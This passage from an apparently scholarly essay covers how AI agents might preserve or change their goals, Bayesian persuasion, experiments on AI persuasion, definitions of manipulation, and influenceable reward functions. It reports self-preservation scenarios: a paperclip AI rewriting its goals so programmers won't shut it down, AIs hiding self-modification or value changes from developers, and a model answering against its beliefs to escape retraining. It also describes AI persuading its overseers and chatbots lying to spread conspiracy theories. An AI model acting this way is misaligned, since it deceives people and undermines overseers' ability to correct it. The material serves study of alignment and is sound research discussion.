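where U(rₜ) is the utility of the resources it uses t days from now and m is the number of days since it made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1, the two rewards are again worth 8 and 10, and it waits.

This complicates the idea of keeping a goal, because the AI's plans will change unless it rewrites its program. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that it cannot be content to let its later preferences prevail, since if it preferred them, it would already have them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man with a similar conflict, who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays but minds it in the normal way when Tuesday arrives. Bostrom says that such a man might be irrational but could still be highly intelligent, meaning good at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence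 as superethical*, replies, following the philosopher Sharon Street, that such a man would book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anesthetic, then cancel it on the day. By Bostrom's own argument, he should want to remove the conflict.

An AI might still not rewrite its utility function. Its creators may have made this impossible, or it may wait so that they don't find out it can change itself. It may also have other ways to control its later self. Miller and Yampolskiy describe one strategy, in which the AI leaves its later self less intelligent or less well informed, so that the later self follows the AI's instructions for fear of making a worse decision on its own. This would be risky if the AI couldn't anticipate the situations its later self would face. Relativity also poses a difficulty, because m measures elapsed time and the later self could slow its own clock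 by travelling close to the speed of light.

An AI that discounted the future at a constant rate would not have this problem, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose a utility function that discounts this way if they can.

### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

Miller and Yampolskiy's AI treats its later self almost as another agent, whose behavior it can improve by changing its own goals. The same reasoning applies to agents that really are separate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would realize that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and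 what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

Blackmail gives the AI another reason to change its goals. Suppose it has 100 tons of paperclips, and a blackmailer threatens to destroy 60 unless it hands over 40. The AI gives in, because that leaves it with 60 tons instead of 40. The blackmailer makes the threat because he can predict this. But if the AI gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail, and he can see that it has done so, he gains nothing by threatening it and it keeps all 100 tons.

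Miller and colleagues argue that an AI may gain more by changing its goal than by only behaving as if it had, because others may respond to the goal itself. For example, a villain might threaten to destroy everything the AI values unless it changes its utility function, then use a scanner to check whether it has. The AI therefore benefits from a change only if it cares how others will treat it and they can observe its utility function at least in part. A resolute agent might not need to change its goal. Häggström notes that one recent approach to decision theory, related to the updateless theory that recommends paying Omega, seems to let an agent refuse such demands.

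There are other exceptions. According to Omohundro, a system that had become very poor might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather lose some of its goals than be destroyed. Bostrom adds that an agent might discard part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and would hardly ever matter. An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

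In most of these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goal. They are exceptions to the fourth step of the argument, which is only that keeping a goal *usually* serves it, and they support the fifth. But a series of changes, each of which an AI approves at the time, can leave it with a goal quite unlike the first. By the time the AI in the story is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Later it meets thousands of rivals, and competition forces them all to keep trading away parts of their original goals, until they have almost the same utility function, in which paperclips count for very little.

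### When a theory no longer contains the goal

So far, the AI has known exactly what its goal is. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes how new knowledge could make this unclear. An agent that has learned classical physics might want to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that refers to the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its new theory may not mention them at all. The agent can then no longer tell which states of the world would satisfy its goal, even though it hasn't come to want something else.

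The goal-preservation argument doesn't show how an agent would restate its goal in the terms of a new theory. The agent can't use its present goal to choose among the possible restatements, because that goal doesn't yet rank anything the new theory describes.

De Blanc proposes a translation based on the structure of the two theories. Let φ(o | s) be the probability that state s in the new theory corresponds to state o in the old one. The utility of s is then

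U′(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U(o).

The agent looks for a translation φ from one theory to the other, and a second translation back, that make the two theories' predictions match as closely as possible. These predictions cover both the effects of the agent's actions and what it will see.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes that the corridor has four locations, then learns that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. The best translation the computer found was as follows.

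| Location in the new theory | Corresponding location in the old theory |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second or third, about equally likely |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The agent should therefore go to the fifth location, the new right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand in the second location, the translation would give the second of the five a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. The agent is unlikely to have valued the middle of the corridor at one half all along, so in this case the translation seems to add to the goal as well as preserve it.

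De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc and that it would take too much computation for large theories. One could avoid the problem by defining an agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which are defined the same way whatever theory it holds, but the agent might then manipulate its inputs instead of changing the world. People don't stop wanting a table when they learn that it is mostly empty space, so they seem to manage without either solution, but it isn't clear how.

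Petersen finds a similar gap even in goals whose concepts survive as the AI learns. The goal "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips too small to hold any paper, or paperclips that nobody will ever use because the AI has turned all the people into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out the details of its own final goal. But it seems that it could do this only by some further standard, which would then be its real goal.

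Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's possible goals and its beliefs fit together. An AI looking for coherence would ask what its designers wanted paperclips for, and Petersen thinks it would go on to consider everyone's goals, which is close to ethical reasoning. That last step is doubtful. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone could be perfectly coherent and want to maximise suffering. An AI with a simple enough goal would also have nothing to work out. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

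### Beliefs that might motivate by themselves

Perhaps some knowledge could change even a perfectly clear goal. *Superintelligence 9*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's work, quotes the philosopher John Danaher's version of this idea. Suppose there are moral facts, and anyone who believes them is necessarily motivated to act on them. A more intelligent being should have more true beliefs, including moral ones. A sufficiently intelligent AI would then act morally, whatever goal it started with.

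Bostrom's reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Skill at finding means to ends is equally useful for curing diseases and for counting grains of sand. The thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, the position that Lewis's argument about desire and belief was meant to support. But Bostrom offers three replies that don't depend on Hume:

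- An AI might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief.
- It might be very intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.
- Its mind might contain nothing that works like a human belief or desire.

Danaher expects a firm believer in moral facts to reject the first reply, arguing that moral beliefs would override everything else. The second reply is harder to answer because an AI can be good at achieving its goals without having true beliefs about every subject.

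Häggström makes a related point in response to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They had argued that a superintelligent AI must be able to reason about ethics, and so would see what was wrong with, for instance, killing everyone to win at the board game Go. Häggström agrees that it could reason about ethics and work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the total amount of pleasure in the world. But it wants to win at Go, and neither fact gives it a reason to care. The AI would change its goal only if three claims that philosophers dispute were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it must act on it.

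Häggström doubts that they are all true, but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, the result might not be good for people. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, an AI that followed it might replace human beings with something that got more pleasure from the same resources.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so it can't establish that a particular AI will keep its goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), Danaher notes that Bostrom's defence needs only the claim that an AI *could* have a stable and overwhelming final goal. A superintelligent AI that kept revising its goals might end up at one of a limited number of stable ones, depending on the goals it started with. This possibility, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong, lies between an AI being able to settle on almost any goal and being able to settle only on the morally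 right one.

### Learning where one's values came from

Other discoveries might weaken an AI's values without replacing them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill caused her belief. The trees could still be native to Australia, but she no longer has any good reason to think so.

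Evolutionary debunking arguments treat values in the same way. According to these arguments, people's values are unjustified because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. Some of these arguments cover all moral values, and others only particular ones, such as the preference for one's own species.

The arguments are very controversial, but an AI that had learned its values from people might accept one even if it was unsound. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by keeping the arguments out of the training data. The premises are scattered throughout what people have written, and an AI that noticed the omission might infer that its developers were hiding a good argument. If the AI first encountered the arguments after training, values that had seemed secure might shift. Developers could instead train it to accept some of them, such as those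 against favoring one's own species. The AI might then generalise too far and stop thinking that friends and family matter. It might also conceal a change of values until training was over.

How far such an argument could change an AI's values depends on why the AI holds them. The paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't depend on believing that paperclips are good, so learning that the goal came from a programmer's whim would make no difference to it. An AI that valued honesty only because it believed honesty was right would stop valuing it if it lost that belief, much as the woman with the lottery tickets would lose interest in her ticket if she stopped believing it would win. The AI could still want to do what is right, though it might no longer have much idea what that was.

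### Language models

The agents in these arguments have a definite utility function and can predict how a change to it would affect their behavior. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no utility function written into their programs. Developers alter these models by training them, first to predict text and then to produce answers that score well. But a model can affect how training changes it, because the changes depend on its answers.

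Suppose a model worked out that training would weaken its honesty unless it gave the answer its developers expected, so it gave that answer instead of the one it believed. Its reasoning would be close to that of a realistic agent, or of the robot that walked around the user.

Such reasoning would not show that the model had a stable final goal, because a model could reproduce an argument for protecting its values without having the same values from one conversation to the next. The example also shows how awkward goal preservation can be, since a model that tries to stay honest by giving an answer it doesn't believe has already been less than honest.

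Stronger evidence would come from testing whether a model's stated values also guide its actions in different settings and over long tasks. A model with stable goals can still change its behavior when its beliefs change. If developers trained a model to believe that a safe medicine was dangerous, it should stop recommending the medicine, just as the gardener covered his seedlings after the frost warning. The change would suggest an unstable goal only if the model also cared less about patients' health.

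Even a model with stable values might not protect them from change. The two robots that relied on their present reward function had the same faulty function, but only one avoided the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the training method may determine which kind of agent developers get, since some common reinforcement learning algorithms seem naturally to account for future changes to their goals, while others seem to ignore them.

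## Whether an agent can be steered through its beliefs

An agent that protects its utilities from any change can still be influenced, because its choices also depend on its credences. If the teacher's friend had hidden the bad forecast from her, she would have left her umbrella at home, even though her values were the same. Someone who controls what an agent learns may therefore control much of what it does. This is easiest with people who reason badly, but it can also work on an agent that conditionalises on everything it hears and knows exactly what the other person is trying to do.

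### A judge who reasons perfectly

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she is willing to convict if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction and 0 from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full results.

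If he investigates nothing, she always acquits. If he orders an investigation that reveals the truth every time, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so a flag raises the judge's credence in guilt to exactly 0.5 and she convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't inconsistent either, because convicting the flagged defendants was already among her best plans before she saw any results, and she carries that plan out.

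Her credence in guilt rises to 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and falls to 0 in the rest. On average it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before. This holds for any investigation. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the possible results, then

Σᵢ p(Eᵢ) × p(guilty | Eᵢ) = p(guilty).

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule requires only that the average of an agent's possible later credences, weighted by their probability, equal the agent's current credence. A prosecutor who can design any investigation he likes can therefore produce any spread of later credences with that average.

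The restriction protects the judge from anyone who wants to make her confident of something she thinks unlikely. Suppose an investigation has a probability q of bringing her credence to t or higher. Her average later credence is then at least q × t, so

q ≤ p(guilty) / t.

If she thought a wrongful conviction was nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would convict only if her credence in guilt was 0.9 or higher, and the prosecutor could get at most 33 per cent of defendants convicted. If she convicted at 0.5 but started with a credence of 0.01, he could get at most 2 per cent convicted.

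But the restriction applies only to her average credence. Her verdict changes abruptly at 0.5, so the prosecutor can raise the conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent without moving that average. She also gains nothing from his investigation. She would be right 70 per cent of the time if she acquitted everyone, and she is right equally often when she follows the flags, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 40 unflagged ones. Good's theorem guarantees only that free information won't make her worse off on average, which doesn't protect the 30 innocent people she convicts.

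Kamenica and Gentzkow also show how to find the persuader's best result in general. They plot his payoff against the listener's credence, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. In the court case, this curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a credence of 0 to 1 at a credence of 0.5, so at a credence of 0.3 his best result is 0.6. If the payoff graph is already concave, he does best to reveal nothing. The same reasoning applies to people who choose what to learn themselves. If we set aside the test's value for treatment, the man who declined a medical test did best to stay uninformed, because his peace of mind was a concave function of his credence.

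All this assumes that the prosecutor cannot hide a result he dislikes and that the judge can list everything that might be true. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a post about persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that defining this set of possibilities would be practically impossible in most cases.

### Listeners who are easier to steer

Suppose a landlord has letters from ten former tenants. Each tenant had a 0.6 chance of writing a favorable letter if he runs the building well, and a 0.4 chance if he runs it badly. A woman thinking of renting from him starts with a credence of 0.5 that he runs it well. He shows her three favorable letters, all genuine.

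If she treats them as three letters picked at random, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and her credence rises to 0.77. But the probability that he would have at least three favorable letters is 0.99 if he ran the building well and 0.83 if he ran it badly. If she knows he chose three favorable letters out of ten, her credence should rise only to 0.54.

The woman does not have the protection that the judge had. By her own starting credences, the landlord had a 91 per cent chance of being able to raise her credence to 0.77. Even if she became certain that the building was badly run whenever he had fewer than three good letters to show, her average later credence would be 0.70. She would predictably be too trusting, even though every statement she read was true.

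*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI can exploit this weakness. In the experiment, participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. When the instructions allowed OpenAI's GPT-4o to lie, arguing for a theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against one lowered it by 12.9.

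When the experimenters told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, its case against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before, while its case for them raised belief by only 4.6 points. The chatbot still moved people towards mostly false theories, presumably because it chose which facts to mention. However, about 6 per cent of the checkable claims it made for the theories were still clearly false, so this isn't a pure test of selective evidence.

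In the versions where the chatbot could lie, a second conversation correcting its false claims reduced belief to below its starting level. The effect of the landlord's letters would be harder to undo this way because they contain nothing false to correct. Someone would have to tell the woman about the other seven.

A persuader has another way to influence a listener whose utility depends on her beliefs. The woman in the earlier example prefers whichever she had been expecting to choose, $60 or a coin toss. If a friend convinces her that she will choose the coin toss, she does choose it, as the friend predicted. But she ends up worse off than if she had expected to take the money, even though nobody lied to her and she made no mistake in updating her beliefs.

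If someone's values are underdefined until they have to answer a question, a persuader may not need to provide evidence. In the 1948 survey, an interviewer could have doubled Americans' support for admitting communist reporters just by changing the order of the questions. The limit on how often the prosecutor can succeed does not apply here, because it concerns credences, and the respondents' credences may not have changed.

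### What experiments with AI have found

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports that discussing the evidence for a conspiracy theory can weaken belief in it. Psychologists used to doubt that facts could change such beliefs, which many thought served a need for control or certainty. In the study, 2,190 believers each described a theory and their evidence for it. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to answer that evidence, while others discussed a neutral topic. Belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than among the others, and by 12.3 points more in a second experiment. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up thinking it more likely false than true, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

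The largest study so far is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, and supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

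In that study, giving the model information about the person made it more persuasive by less than half a point on average, although many people had expected AI to persuade by tailoring its arguments to the individual. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though it found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

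It is harder to change people's minds about presidential candidates. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, a 2025 study described in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100. The 2,306 participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). When the same researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, support among skeptics rose by nearly 15 points, PsyPost reports. People presumably had less settled opinions about psychedelics than about Trump.

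The newest experiments compare AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and it still beat them by 4.1 points.

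The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it roughly match the debaters' message length and writing time. It had been writing 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. So the AI seems to have won mainly by providing more information, not by arguing more skillfully. The information didn't have to be right. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

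How long the effects last varies a good deal.

| What the conversation was about | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | No measurable loss |
| A British policy issue (2025 study) | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| A US presidential candidate | 1 month | About a third |
| A British policy issue (debater study) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

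In the last row, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer detect.

A person who conditionalises cannot expect her credence to drift back in this way. Her average future credence has to equal her present one, just as the judge's did, so if she knew that most of the change would fade, she should have changed her mind less. The fading may mean that people overreacted to what they heard, or that they forgot it. The change in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because the chatbot answered the specific evidence people had given for them.

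All of these participants had agreed to discuss the subject. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 Americans used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could bring up the topic naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

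The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and 40 per cent of the people in the hidden campaign never saw it mentioned. Even those who saw the arguments moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. They also became slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

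### Beliefs, preferences and actions

Most of these studies measured how much people agreed with a policy, which depends both on what they think it would do and on what they want. PsyPost reports that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' experiments lost more than half of their effect when they could not use facts and evidence. The persuasiveness of facts suggests that the chatbots mainly changed beliefs, and that preferences between policies changed as a result, as the standard view would predict.

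More claims might also persuade people for other reasons. Someone who hears 37 claims in favor of a policy might take the number alone as a sign that the case is strong, or might start to care about something the claims drew her attention to. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data why more claims are more persuasive. None of these studies measured people's values separately from their beliefs, which the proposed experiment about closing the main street would do, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can change what people want for its own sake.

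In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions. It also raised signing by 16 percentage points, but this was the smallest increase among the eight strategies.

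The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already had. A woman who has always wanted nuclear disarmament might sign because the chatbot asked her to and helped her decide when to do it. Her preference for disarmament wouldn't have changed, and perhaps her beliefs about it wouldn't have either. Steering people's beliefs is therefore not the only way to steer what they do.

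AI also persuaded people to donate more money. In the study that included the debaters, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

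### Could a superintelligence persuade people of anything?

The case that an agent can be steered through its beliefs starts from the fact that persuasion is a skill, and nothing suggests the best humans are near its limit. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could overtake elite human persuaders because information is so important to persuasion, and in 2026 it did. A superintelligence could consider far more arguments than any person, predict how a particular listener would respond to each, and use whichever would work. It could do this in millions of conversations at once and learn from all of them. It might need to persuade only the few people responsible for checking or restraining it.

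A superintelligence that meant well could also be dangerous in this way. Suppose developers taught an AI moral philosophy by having philosophers grade its arguments. The AI would be rewarded for arguments that convinced philosophers, and in ethics we often have no independent way to check whether a convincing argument is correct. The AI might sincerely recommend a terrible mistake and be very hard to disagree with.

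However, an ideal listener would give a persuader's case less weight the more able the persuader was. If the landlord had a thousand letters, he could certainly find three good ones however badly he ran the building, so seeing them should leave the woman's credence at 0.5. Similarly, if an AI could make an equally compelling case for any conclusion, a compelling case from it would be no evidence that the conclusion was true. This is a good reason to distrust such an AI, but people might not manage to, because they may find it hard not to believe an argument when they can't find a flaw in it. A listener who discounted everything the AI said would also not benefit when it was right.

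The experiments also suggest practical limits. In the debater study, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. This difference was associated with 4.2 points of persuasion. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the number again might add about another 4 points. But the AI was already writing about 1,900 words in some 14 minutes. Tripling that would mean over 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, so a much more persuasive AI would have to find better arguments.

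Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. The 2025 study estimated that training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while a change in how OpenAI trained one of its models after the initial stage added 3.5. It also estimated that combining everything that helped would have an effect of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who were initially opposed. These effects are large for one conversation, but far from the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

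An AI also has to get people to listen, and to keep listening while rivals argue the opposite. Velez and colleagues' result is the best evidence that this is difficult, but they tested a restrained set of instructions on people who had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand. People might listen more to an AI they had relied on for years, or to one that controlled most of what they read.

These limits make it doubtful that a superintelligence could persuade most people of almost anything in a single conversation. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could persuade particular people over a long relationship, because no one has tested that.

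### When influence is manipulation

Influence can be powerful without being manipulative, and definitions of manipulation disagree about some common cases. Suppose the landlord has a chatbot show the woman the three good letters. The chatbot says nothing false but doesn't mention the other seven.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation by its process. A manipulator deliberately gets around or weakens someone's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information, and so puts them in what the philosopher Robert Noggle calls a "faulty mental state". A rational persuader is open about their goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to think them over. The paper treats deception as the special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

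On one reading, the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Another possible test is whether the person would reject the means of influence if she understood them.

| Definition | Did the chatbot manipulate her? |
|---|---|
| It deliberately caused a false belief | Yes, if the landlord meant her to think the letters were typical |
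| It deliberately got around her capacity to reason | Yes, if he counted on her not asking about other letters |
| It used a prohibited technique and was likely to cause significant harm | Probably not, if the apartment is merely disappointing |
| It used means she would reject if she understood them | Yes, if she would object to learning how he chose the letters |

Most of these answers depend on facts outside the conversation. If the woman assumes that landlords show only their best letters, she won't overrate them, and she may not mind. The judge was in this position because she knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. His conduct was not manipulation under the process definition, even though he got 30 innocent people convicted.

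The definition based on harm gives the least attractive answer. If the apartment turned out to have a dangerous boiler, the landlord would have done more damage, but that seems irrelevant to whether he treated the woman fairly when he showed her the letters. Lawmakers may still have good reason to concentrate on serious harm, because every advertisement is selective and no regulator could pursue them all.

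The process definition is more useful to a developer testing a model before release, because the developer can look for manipulative tactics without waiting for anyone to be harmed. But in nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior. The studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro discuss public policy, health or finance while pursuing a hidden goal. Their design didn't count one-sided information as manipulation, because even the comparison group read cards that favored one option. By that standard, the landlord's three letters would be part of the baseline against which manipulation is measured.

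The best explanation of why selective truth can be wrong seems to be that the woman would reject the method if she understood it. This test gives her a say in which kinds of influence are acceptable, and it distinguishes her case from the judge's. But it works only if her standards for judging the method stay the same. If the chatbot also persuaded her that there is nothing wrong with hiding unfavorable letters, she might no longer object when she found out.

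## Which preferences an AI should serve when it can change them

An AI that tries to give people what they want faces a difficulty if it can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces this difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food.

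Perhaps Alice has learned something. If her doctor has just told her that the lab mixed up the blood samples and she is healthy, the assistant can order the food, because she would have made an exception for this case if she had thought of it. If she is only hungry, she is like the saver on payday, and her earlier request was her version of the locked account. It is harder to know what to do if the assistant caused the change. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then eat badly and feel truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

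### A model of changeable evaluations

Most methods for aligning AI with people's preferences represent those preferences by a single fixed reward function, which scores the AI's actions and their results. Carroll and colleagues let the function vary with the person's cognitive state, written θ. This includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her beliefs, emotions and tastes. Their model has four parts:

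- the possible states of the world, s, and the possible cognitive states, θ
- the actions, a, that the AI can take
- the probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) that, after action a, the world will be in state s′ and the person in cognitive state θ′
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, giving the score that someone in that cognitive state would assign to the action and its result.

The AI can change people in this model because its action affects θ′ as well as s′. Someone in one cognitive state can also evaluate what the AI would do when she is in another, as Alice did when she asked it to refuse her later requests.

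A policy π specifies what the AI will do in every situation. Over H steps, a person in cognitive state θ would give the policy an expected total score of

V_θ(π) = E_π [ Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where the sum runs over the H steps. A cognitive state is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. If a single policy has the highest V_θ for every reachable θ, the AI can follow it however often the person changes her mind. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. Knowing what the person would want in each cognitive state is then not enough to determine what the AI should do, and someone has to decide whose evaluation counts.

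Because θ includes beliefs, an AI that could pass the frost warning on to the gardener would face two evaluations that favor different acts, although his values are the same in both. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be strange to count this as a change in his reward function. They suggest that the AI could score everything as he would if his beliefs were correct, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving him. If the standard view were true of people, this would remove the ambiguity. But current methods of learning people's preferences don't separate beliefs from tastes, much as the insurance company couldn't tell its two homeowners apart. Correcting beliefs also doesn't settle what the AI should do about a change in values.

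### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him one, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. He scores these actions as follows.

| | AI shows him a conspiracy theory | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a believer | 100 | −100 |

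Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him these theories, even if he has become a believer. Bob as a believer wants it always to show them to him, even if he has stopped believing. No policy is best by both evaluations. Over three steps, starting from ordinary Bob, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Never show him theories | Always show him theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 30 | −300 |
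| Bob as a believer | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's approval at each step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because ordinary Bob sees it, and each later one scores 100. Doing nothing scores 10 per step. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0, so the AI does better to leave him alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and converting him scores 100, so it does better to convert him.

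This does not depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two evaluations where the AI can cause an irreversible change. They prove that if the person's average approval per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises momentary approval and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. This is because the continuing gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss.

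Ordinary Bob could try to protect himself by reporting a much stronger dislike, say −10,000. But then the believer could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that they are on the same scale, an assumption Isaacs questioned when Pettigrew averaged the utilities of different parents.

Most people would probably side with ordinary Bob. The paper compares him with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would leave her energised. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. These are the same scores as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores and how the AI's actions change them must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot recommend both nudging Diana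 and leaving Bob alone.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that developers might give an AI. All of them go wrong in at least some cases.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The AI makes her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI may influence her in any way that she will end up approving of |
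| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds her to preferences she would have outgrown, or makes her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The one she would have had at each step without the AI | The AI ignores how she has actually changed |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how her evaluations develop | The AI can often do nothing useful |
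| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen cognitive state | Someone has to choose it, and may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | That of every reachable cognitive state | Doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy |

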